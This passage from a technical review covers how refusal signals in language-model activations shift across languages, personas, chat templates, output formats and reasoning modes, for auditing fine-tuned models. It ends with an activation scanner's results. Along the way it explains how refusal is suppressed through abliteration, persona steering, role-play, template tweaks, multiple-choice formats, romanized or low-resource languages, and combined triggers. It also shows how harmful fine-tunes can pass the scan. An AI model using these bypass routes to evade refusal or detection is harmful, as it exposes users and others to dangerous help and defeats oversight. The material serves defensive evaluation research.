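where *c* is the compliance rate. An effect of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means that nothing changed. For Belarusian prompts, removing the English direction raised compliance from 0.247 to 0.998, so the effect is 0.751 / 0.753, or almost exactly 1. For English prompts, removing the Bashkir direction raised it from 0.049 to 0.059, and the effect is 0.010 / 0.951, or about 0.01. The English direction controls refusal in Belarusian, while the Bashkir direction does almost nothing in English.

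The full set of normalized effects is:

| Direction fitted on | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The figure of −1.30 is negative because removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 72.2%. The model refused more often without that direction, so the direction isn't what makes it refuse.

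Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are also noisy, because dividing by a small remainder magnifies any error. After Ivanova removed the Belarusian direction, the 95% interval for compliance in Bashkir was 86.9% to 92.1%, which includes the starting rate, so the measured effect of 0.13 may be due to chance.

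Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian but left it at 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) reports better results in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, where pushing activations along the English direction restored nearly all refusals in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In smaller models, though, most apparent refusals were statements that the model was unsure about the language. In Arabic, the same intervention usually reduced refusal. The Arabic result is hard to reconcile with the PolyRefuse results, and it comes from a small study by one person.

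Ivanova also found that the similarity between languages' refusal directions depends on the layer. At layer 30, where the English direction was extracted, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. Bashkir matched English best around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik matched it best at layers 20 to 25. A reviewer who reads only the layer that works best in English may therefore miss a refusal signal that appears earlier or later in another language.

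These results come from one model, and no native speaker of the three languages checked the translations. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to review them and was least confident about the Bashkir translations.

### Scores can fall while the ranking survives

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. From high-resource to low-resource languages, Gemma's refusal rate fell least, from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's fell most, from 85.6% to 28.8%.

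The researchers then fitted one direction on ten high-resource languages together and used it to score prompts in the other 13. In most languages the AUROC stayed above 0.85, even where the model seldom refused. However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, but it had to be added more strongly for low-resource prompts.

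Refusal can fall sharply in another language while AUROC barely changes. In an invented example, a model refuses every prompt that scores above 8, and harmful and harmless scores are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. In English, harmful prompts average 12 and harmless ones 4, so the model refuses 98% of the harmful prompts. In another language, the averages are 7 and 1. They are three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98, but only 31% of the harmful prompts score above 8. A threshold of 4 would catch 93% of the harmful prompts in that language and wrongly flag 7% of the harmless ones.

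Aziz and colleagues call their direction a harmfulness direction, but they built it much like a refusal direction, taking the difference in mean activations at the final token from the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most. Under Zhao and colleagues' distinction, a reading at that position should track the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm. The result may therefore be weaker evidence about harm recognition than the paper's title suggests. It is more directly relevant to a reviewer, because it shows that a projection very close to the refusal projection can still rank prompts well in a language where the model rarely refuses. AUROC alone would not reveal the low refusal rate, so the reviewer also needs the level of the scores.

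The measured gap also depends on the judge. The original PolyRefuse study and Aziz and colleagues both tested Gemma-2-9B in Yoruba on 572 harmful prompts. The original study translated the replies back into English and used a guard model to judge them, which gave a compliance rate of 56.6%. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies directly, and it classified only 33.4% as non-refusals. They also checked 600 replies by hand and disagreed with GPT-4o-mini on 45, including 32 that it had wrongly classified as refusals. A reviewer should use the same judge for the reference and the candidate, and treat absolute rates in languages like Yoruba with caution.

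### Failing to recognize harm, or failing to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it and complied anyway. The replies can look identical, but the activations should differ. The refusal projection is low in both cases, while the harm score is low only if the model didn't detect the harm.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tried to separate the two in 18 languages, which they sorted into four tiers by training data. They made a harmless version of each of 385 harmful prompts by replacing only the harmful phrase, so that a probe couldn't rely on length or sentence structure. Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of the translated harmful prompts in the top tier and more than 70% in the lower two.

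Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate harm probe for each language. In the top three tiers, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85, even for languages in which the models mostly complied. They call this subthreshold activation, meaning the harm signal is present but doesn't move the activation far enough along the refusal direction. The probes did worse in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in the late layers. Guaraní was the most extreme case, with harmful and harmless prompts overlapping at every layer. They conclude that harm recognition itself breaks down in these lowest-tier languages.

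The Guaraní result supports that conclusion better than the Yoruba and Zulu results do. The Yoruba and Zulu probes used activations at the last token of the template, where the refusal signal forms. A probe at that position could also fail in late layers if the model recognized harm in Yoruba but did not refuse. Ifebi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and most of the cases they classified were mixed, with both the harm and refusal signals weakened.

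Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, directly challenge the claim that harm stays decodable. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a probe might separate them by style. Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, once with such easy harmless prompts and once with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions worded to sound dangerous. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B:

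| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With look-alike prompts, the English probe is barely better than guessing in Amharic. Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for many languages, gave similar results. Poor translation might explain the Amharic figure, since the Amharic prompts matched the originals worst when Balani and Panda translated them back. Translation is a less likely explanation for Telugu. The Telugu prompts matched the originals about as well as the Arabic and Vietnamese ones did, but AUROC fell five to ten times as far in Telugu. The way a model splits text may contribute. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, but it also needs more than five in Hindi, where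 AUROC fell little.

These results show that an English probe fails in Amharic, but not that the model fails to recognize harm there. Balani and Panda never fitted a probe on Amharic prompts, so they can't rule out that the harm direction rotated, as it did when instruction tuning changed Gemma-3. They also chose the best English layer separately for each test, layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the look-alikes. An English probe may transfer less well from the later layer regardless of the prompts. Like the other two teams, they read activations only at the last token of the template.

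*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) avoided most of these problems. It studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using harmful prompts and matched harmless ones. Kompella and Mahajan fitted a separate harm direction for each of six languages, reading activations over the prompt instead of at the point where the model gives its verdict. Around the middle of the network, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of the five Indian languages. The English direction was longer (37, against 22 to 25 for the others), so English prompts gave a stronger harm signal.

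The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction and largest in the last layers. Yet when Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length produced a refusal rate of about 13%. So the model's activations encoded the harm in these languages, and strengthening that signal was often enough to make the model refuse.

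The paper suggests a reason why a model might recognize a harmful prompt but not refuse it. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. For harmful prompts, English and the Indian languages used many of the same experts in the middle layers but almost none of the same ones by the last layer. Refusal could therefore fail in one language and not in the others. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same pattern and complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages, compared with 7% in English.

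Overall, a failure to act seems the better explanation for languages that a model handles reasonably well. The Sarvam experiment, the middle tiers of Minionese and the refusals that came back when Aziz and colleagues added their direction all support it. For the languages a model handles worst, a failure to recognize harm probably contributes as well. The Guaraní and Amharic probe results suggest this, as do Qwen2.5-7B's replies in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. The model refused 4.4% of harmful Amharic prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals had no useful connection to harm.

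A model may also not understand the request in such languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, counts off-target and incoherent replies separately from refusals and compliance, and found these off-target and incoherent replies more common in African languages than in English, even for harmless prompts. Under the instructions Aziz and colleagues gave it, GPT-4o-mini counts a garbled reply as a failure to refuse, so part of the measured gap may reflect poor language ability rather than willingness to help with harm.

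### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

If scores in a language are merely lower, a new threshold can correct for that. Aziz and colleagues kept the direction from the high-resource languages and chose a separate threshold for each low-resource language. They used a few harmful and harmless prompts in that language to find the threshold that best balanced missed harmful prompts against false alarms. One or two examples of each kind often improved the results. Fitting a new direction on so few examples usually worked worse, because it requires estimating thousands of numbers instead of one.

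A threshold from so few examples is still rough. If the reviewer in the invented language above sets the threshold halfway between the averages of *n* harmful and *n* harmless examples, the threshold's standard error is 2/√(2*n*), which is 1 for two examples of each kind and 0.25 for 32. A threshold that is too high by 1 catches 84% of harmful prompts instead of 93%.

The main experiment used ten directions instead of one, and 32 examples of each kind per language. When a small classifier labeled a prompt harmful, the method added the directions to the model's activations. Otherwise, it removed them. In the low-resource languages, average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

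Without examples from the target language, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but hurt Llama, whose gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 26.6 percentage points with no intervention to 19.0. With the examples, Llama's gap grew to 41.5. Calibrating on one low-resource language worked about equally well in others for Gemma, but much less well for Llama. A threshold set for Swahili may therefore not suit Amharic.

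The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the classifier had labelled 94% as harmless. Of those that Qwen still answered, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, and Qwen answered them even with the direction added. In Amharic, Qwen did this for 52% of all harmful requests. A better threshold can't fix these failures in Qwen, and a high projection does not guarantee a refusal.

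### Why the reference model must be read in the same language

A threshold set on English activations would give false alarms in other languages for many unmodified models. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, 2026) found the same problem with another direction, which separates a model's normal assistant behavior from role-play. They tested Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using a cutoff that earlier researchers had set on English activations. Ordinary replies fell below the cutoff in all 30 other languages, and furthest below in low-resource ones. For refusal itself, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026) found that little of the English signal remains in four African languages.

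Harmful prompts in a candidate model might average 7 on the refusal projection in both Amharic and Korean, and 12 in English. If the reference model averages 7 in Amharic and 11 in Korean, the candidate inherited the low Amharic reading and lost refusal signal only in Korean. You can't tell these two cases apart from the candidate's readings alone.

A harm probe wouldn't show whether a model never learned to refuse in a language or lost its refusal later, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal while leaving harm detectable, the same pattern seen in a low-resource language. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that low-rank fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 runs across seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage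 points, although a linear probe could still detect the harm.

The reference reading also helps show how much a given drop matters. In the invented example, the model refuses when the reading is above 8, and harmful prompts average 12 in English and 7 in the other language. If a fine-tune lowers both averages by 1.5, refusal falls from 98% to 89% in English and from 31% to 11% in the other language. The larger loss in Korean after the Tiny Aya fine-tune may also be due to a lower starting average.

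For the same reason, a reviewer should set each language's threshold on the reference model and use the same threshold for the candidate. If harmless prompts in the invented language still average 1, refitting the threshold on the candidate would lower it from 4 to 3.25, and it would flag 87% of the harmful prompts, compared with 93% before. The reviewer would see only a small change, even though the model had stopped refusing about two thirds of the requests it used to refuse.

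A reviewer should take the refusal direction from a language in which the reference model refuses reliably, usually English. In Ivanova's tests, the English direction affected refusal even in Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction had no useful effect. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five refusal directions at once, and only the main one separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages. The others did almost nothing outside English or ranked the prompts in the wrong order. A reviewer who measures several directions should therefore first check on the reference model that each one works in the language being tested.

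Romanized and mixed-language prompts also need their own reference readings. When Ifebi and colleagues rewrote prompts from non-Latin scripts in Latin letters, compliance rose above 95% in several languages, including some in which the models had mostly refused. Mixing English with words from another language raised compliance more evenly across the tiers. A reading in standard written Korean is therefore weak evidence about romanized Korean.

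In some languages, a fine-tune has almost no refusals to remove. Qwen2.5-7B refuses so few harmful requests in Amharic that removing every refusal would raise the compliance rate by only four points. A reviewer would learn little from comparing such a candidate's activations with the reference model's, because both models' replies already show that they are unsafe in Amharic.

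## How well it holds across personas, chat templates and output formats

A threshold set on plain Korean requests may not suit Korean requests that include a persona or ask for the answer in JSON. These additions change the text the model has processed by the time a reviewer reads the refusal projection, so the reading can shift even in an unmodified model. Researchers have measured the projection, or something close to it, for personas and multiple-choice answers. For reply language and tool use, the main evidence is counts of harmful replies and completed tasks.

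### Personas

Early work looked at the user's persona, meaning what the model infers about the person asking. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 13B chat 100 harmful requests, reworded to be less blatant, and it answered 39% of them. They then computed a direction for each of several user personas and added it to, or subtracted it from, the activations at layer 13. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user raised the share answered to 52%.

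The persona directions that changed refusal most also tended to be closest to a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 for the selfish user. That figure is probably inflated, because every direction came from activations read at the answer to yes-or-no questions, and directions built on "yes" answers resembled each other whatever the persona.

Later work on the model's own persona found much less overlap. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared activations under system prompts for and against a compliant character. The persona direction had a cosine similarity of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet adding the persona direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the new replies were incoherent or otherwise broken, and 42.2% complied.

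Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late, by stopping the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. Their design partly guarantees this result, because they added the persona at layer 20, where it could not affect earlier layers. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this largely just cancels the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and refusals still returned to 85.9%. A persona written into a system prompt is present from the first layer and may act at any depth, so a reviewer should read several layers, including late ones.

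The most direct evidence on personas written into prompts is the low refusal projection that Chua and colleagues measured in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The effect may depend on the architecture. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) isolates the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a harmful request. This direction points partly against refusal in every non-transformer model tested, but partly along refusal in transformers, the architecture of most chat models. The transformer result is hard to reconcile with the low projection in Llama, which is also a transformer. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain the conflict.

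The same paper reports that strengthening refusal at the end of the prompt only halved the success of role-play attacks, because the persona shifted the reply back toward the harmful answer as the model wrote it. A normal reading at the end of a persona prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse, and a second reading during the reply is useful here too.

It may also help to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles. They averaged the activations over each reply, then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant behavior to get an axis that measures this shift. Persona prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared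 with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of questions without a persona.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis gives early warning of harmful replies. They assigned the model a role, asked an unrelated question, and asked a harmful one in the next turn. The second reply was harmful more often when the first lay further from the assistant end (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Replies near the assistant end very rarely preceded harmful ones. Distance alone doesn't show what the new character is like, though. The model gave more harmful answers as a "demon" than as an "angel", although the two roles lay about equally far from the assistant.

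Pushing activations toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis made harmful answers much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. A persona can probably do the reverse, turning harmless answers into harmful ones with little change in refusal, and the refusal projection might miss that. Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis are nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen), so measuring both adds information.

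### Chat templates

Changing the chat template changes the token at which the reviewer reads the activation. A model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, and uses the last activation to predict the next token. With the template, the prompt ends with the marker that opens the model's turn, so the next token begins the reply. Without it, the prompt ends with the user's last word, and the model may be predicting a comma or more of the request. Reading the last token in both cases therefore compares a model about to answer with one that may be about to continue the user's sentence. Models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments also refused less without the closing template tokens, so a low reading there can reflect a real loss of refusal in an unmodified model.

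Llorente-Saguer tested how the chat template affects the detection of harmful prompts in four small instruction-tuned models. At the last token, the average AUROC was 0.972 without the template and 0.993 with it. The gain was larger at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, where the share of harmful prompts detected rose from 69.3% to 90.8%. Qwen3.5 improved most, from 55.7% to 85.8%.

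Llorente-Saguer fitted a new direction and chose a new layer for each version of the prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best layer moved from 6 to 11. So the test shows that harm remains detectable without the template, but it doesn't show that a direction fitted with the template still works without it. The test also measured harm detection, not the refusal projection, which may depend even more on the template.

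*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that adding one character to the end of the chat template can be enough to undo refusal.

An extra token at the end of the template also shifts every position counted from the end. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the fifth token from the end of the prompt, which in the Llama 3 template is the marker that closes the user's turn. If a fine-tuner's template has one more token at the end, the same rule selects the token after the marker. A reviewer should locate the marker itself instead of counting back from the end.

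Many fine-tunes come with their own chat template. Running both models with the reference model's template prevents a difference in templates from being mistaken for a difference in weights. The candidate's own template is a separate condition to test, because most users will run the model with it.

### Multiple-choice answers, code and JSON

Epifantsev and colleagues provide the clearest activation evidence on output format. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and made an open-ended version of each question by removing the answer options. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open-ended question ten times and sorted the questions by how often it refused. In multiple-choice form, the model almost always picked a letter, even for questions it usually refused in open-ended form. It was about as accurate on those questions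 as on the ones it never refused.

The researchers fitted a refusal direction on other prompts, by comparing those that the model refused with those that it answered. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at layer 11:

| Prompts | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| WMDP questions the model usually refused, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
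| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

Epifantsev and colleagues call this a threefold drop, but it is much larger when scores are measured from the harmless prompts instead of from zero. The open-ended questions score about 0.085 above the harmless prompts and the multiple-choice questions score less than 0.01 above them, so roughly nine tenths of the difference disappears.

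The format itself could explain some of this, since asking for a single letter might lower the reading for any question, harmful or not. Comparing multiple-choice questions with each other avoids this problem. Among open-ended questions, those the model refused more often had higher readings, but in multiple-choice form, the readings no longer differed between questions it usually refused and questions it never refused.

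In a causal test, disabling the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from 77% to about 65%. It also raised the probability that the reply would open like a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. Choosing a letter thus competes with refusal, but these heads account for only a small part of the suppression. In Qwen3-8B, the drop in similarity was much weaker, and the sample of refused questions was small.

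In an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, a multiple-choice question about a hazardous topic gives almost the same activation reading as a harmless prompt, so a reviewer who found that reading in a candidate model would have no reason to suspect the fine-tuning.

The refusal projection is largely unmeasured for code, JSON and tables. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers by asking for a Python string, but that evidence is behavioral. Chua and colleagues did measure activations, but on requests disguised as code, not on open requests for answers in code. The multiple-choice result makes a drop plausible in these formats, because a model that must begin with a required character can't open with "I cannot". However, a model can write a refusal inside a JSON field, which it can't do when its answer is a single letter. A reviewer will have to take reference readings for each of these formats.

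### A required reply language

A user can write in one language and ask for the answer in another. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Punjabi prompts that used persuasive wording to request help with illegal activities. Adding an instruction to answer in English raised the share of harmful replies from 68.89% to 82.22%.

The experiment is small and covers one language and one category of harm. The percentages match 124 and 148 replies out of 180. The 180 prompts are 30 questions, each worded six ways, so they carry less information than 180 independent prompts would.

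The rise also may not mean the model refused less. Mondal and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if a judge model gave it one of the two highest scores on a five-point scale, and a vague or clumsy Punjabi answer would score lower than a fluent English one. They suggest that some of the apparent safety in low-resource languages comes from weak writing ability. They did not read activations, but doing so could help separate the two explanations. The refusal projection at the end of the prompt should fall if the instruction weakens refusal, and stay about the same if it only makes the answers more competent.

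Models sometimes reply in a different language from the prompt without being told to. Mondal and colleagues show an example in which a model answered a Punjabi prompt in Telugu, so a reviewer should record the language of both the prompt and the reply.

### Reasoning mode and tools

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it can still switch between refusing and complying after the point where reviewers usually read its activations. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models. When they fixed the reasoning text, whether a model refused varied much less between attempts. In models trained on another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. Removing refusal directions from the activations raised compliance, but less reliably than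 in non-reasoning models.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the contributions of the activations and the reasoning text in one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They changed the activations to suppress refusal, under three conditions:

| Reasoning text | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| The original text, kept fixed | 39% |
| None | 70% |
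| Written anew while the activations were changed | 94% |

The newly written reasoning kept 48% of its effect after the researchers stopped changing the activations. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on the written reasoning, and a reading at the end of the prompt comes too early to include it. A reviewer should take a second reading at the last token of the reasoning, averaged over several attempts because the text varies. The first reading also needs care, because Qwen3's template turns reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block, which moves the last token of the prompt.

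Behavioral results suggest that reasoning often makes models safer. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested models acting as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine, and measured how much of a harmful task they completed over a conversation of several turns. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next completed 12% to 15% less than the ordinary version in each of the three languages compared. GPT-5.1 was safer with a medium amount of reasoning than with none or a high amount.

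The same study found no consistent effect of language on how easily attackers succeeded against tool-using agents. Talokar and colleagues compared six languages with English in three models, and 13 of the 18 comparisons showed no clear difference. Attacks succeeded more easily in French, Ukrainian and Urdu with Gemini 3 Flash, and less easily in Hindi and Telugu with Qwen3-Next. The models did about equally well on harmless tasks in all seven languages, which suggests that weaker tool use wasn't hiding a loss of refusal in some of them. For Qwen3-Next, though, the researchers attribute the lower attack success mainly to faulty tool calls, whose output didn't serve the harmful purpose.

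These results don't measure the refusal projection, and two of the three models don't have public weights. With an open model, a reviewer could measure the projection just before the first tool call and again after each tool result, since every result adds text that the model processes before generating its next output.

### Why testing one condition at a time is not enough

If language and format had separate effects that simply added up, a reviewer could test each language with plain requests and each format in English, and predict the rest. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, provide data that contradict this. They translated several sets of harmful prompts into 11 languages and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One set consisted of direct requests, and another of adversarial prompts, many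 of them long role-play scenarios. The third column below shows how many of the adversarial prompts Llama would refuse if switching languages changed refusal by the same number of percentage points as it did for direct requests:

| Language | Direct requests refused | Adversarial prompts: refusals predicted | Adversarial prompts: refusals observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.5% | – | 28.9% |
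| Bengali | 80.6% | 12.0% | 56.7% |
| Russian | 93.7% | 25.1% | 54.4% |
| Hindi | 86.4% | 17.8% | 32.2% |
| Turkish | 69.5% | 0.9% | 20.0% |

Switching from English to Bengali made Llama refuse fewer direct requests and more adversarial ones. Because the effect of language changes direction with prompt type, no rescaling of the percentages would make the two effects additive. The pattern also differs between models. Switching to Hindi raised Qwen's refusal rate on adversarial prompts from 18.9% to 58.9% but barely changed Llama's.

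Al Sahili and colleagues doubt that the models are really safer against role-play in Bengali. When the models did answer these prompts, their answers were less harmful outside English, which suggests that they followed the scenario less well. The limit on reply length may also have made those answers look less harmful, since it cut off more non-English text, but it should hardly have affected refusals, which usually come at the start of a reply. Perhaps a model that loses track of the story responds to the harmful request inside it. If so, the refusal projection would be higher for role-play in Bengali than in English, but Al Sahili and colleagues didn't measure this.

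The effects of language and persuasive wording are also not additive when a model already refuses little. In tests by Mondal and colleagues, persuasive wording raised the share of harmful replies in Indian languages by an average of 39.1 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, but only 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which already answered many harmful requests in those languages without persuasive wording.

A review therefore needs a grid of combinations. A small one for a candidate that will serve Korean and Bengali users might combine these values:

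| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Language of request and reply | English and English; Korean and Korean; Korean and English; Bengali and Bengali; Bengali and English |
| Persona | None; a character in the system prompt |
| Output | Ordinary prose; JSON; tools available |
| Reasoning | Off; on |

This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each, the full grid takes 3,840 prompts per model. When reasoning is off, the model processes each prompt only once, with no reply to generate or judge. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier invented examples, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages has a standard error of 0.5 in each combination. Using translations of the same requests throughout makes the combinations easier to compare.

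The reviewer keeps the template fixed across this grid and tests the candidate's own template in a shorter, separate run. Running the reference model first, and checking its replies as well as its readings, also saves work. If the reference model hardly refuses anything in a given combination, as with Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic, the reviewer can note this and drop the combination.

If 60 combinations are too many to test, 15 well-chosen ones can include every pair of values from different rows at least once. They would include the trigger for a candidate that stops refusing whenever a Korean request asks for JSON, but could miss the trigger for one that stops only when such a request also comes with a persona.

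## Scanning a whole model for missing or rotated refusal structure

Testing 60 combinations takes thousands of prompts, so a reviewer may first want to check whether the candidate's refusal looks damaged at all. The Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which Google released as open source in April 2026, tries to do this in 10 to 40 seconds with 96 short English prompts and without generating any replies. Messenger, who developed AMS at Google Cloud, tested it on 14 models.

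### How the scan works

The prompts come in pairs that share most of their wording. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. Messenger wrote 16 pairs for each of three concepts: harmful content, resistance to prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), and "refusal capability", whose pairs contrast, for example, a request for malware with a request for a script that organizes files.

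For each concept, the scanner reads the activation at the last token of every prompt, in layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. At each layer it computes the difference in means and projects all 32 prompts onto it. The separation is

separation = (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) / *σ*_pooled, with *σ*_pooled = √((*σ*₊² + *σ*₋²) / 2)

where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the mean projections of the two groups and *σ*₊ and *σ*₋ their standard deviations. The scanner keeps the layer with the largest separation.

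Its absolute test needs no reference model. It takes the lowest separation among the three concepts and gives a pass above 3.5 standard deviations, a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and a "critical" rating below 2.0. The second test compares the candidate with stored readings from a reference model. The candidate passes if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the reference direction and its separation differs from the reference value by less than 20%.

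The absolute test fits a new direction on every candidate, so it shows whether some direction separates the prompts. That direction may differ from the one the reference model uses for refusal. The name "refusal capability" is misleading, because its pairs are just additional harmful and harmless requests. An abliterated Llama that complied with 93% of harmful prompts still scored 5.96 on this concept, far above the limit. A high score is weak evidence that a model refuses, because models can still detect harm after abliteration.

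### Results on 14 models

Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark and searched the start of each reply for refusal phrases. These are the results for eight of the models, with the separation on harmful content:

| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
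| Gemma-2-9b-it | Instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Instruction-tuned | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b | Uncensored | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | Abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | Abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
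| DarkIdol-Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |

Across all 14 models, those with a larger separation tended to comply less. The correlation was −0.546, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. When Messenger used only the models' ranks, the correlation weakened to −0.423, which could be due to chance. Eight models had a separation above 3.5 on harmful content, and their compliance ranged from 5% to 100%.

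Some of the noise probably comes from the behavioral test. It measured 57% compliance for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports 0.7% for the same model, using different prompts and a language model as judge. The test's JailbreakBench prompts include milder categories such as expert advice, and its search for refusal phrases counts a harmless reply without such a phrase as compliance.

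The limits of 3.5 and 2.0 came from the same models that Messenger used to evaluate them. The 3.5 limit, for instance, is just high enough for the abliterated Llama to get a warning. To check how well such limits generalize, Messenger left out each of the 14 models in turn, recalculated the limits from the other 13 and classified the one left out. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%). With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 45% to 88%.

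Two of the four errors arguably reflect bad labels. The scan rated Mistral critical, and Mistral complied with nearly everything, although it was labeled an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The scan also rated the abliterated Llama more severely than its label, which the model's compliance rate seems to justify. The other two errors are real misses, because the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol passed the scan but complied with almost every harmful prompt.

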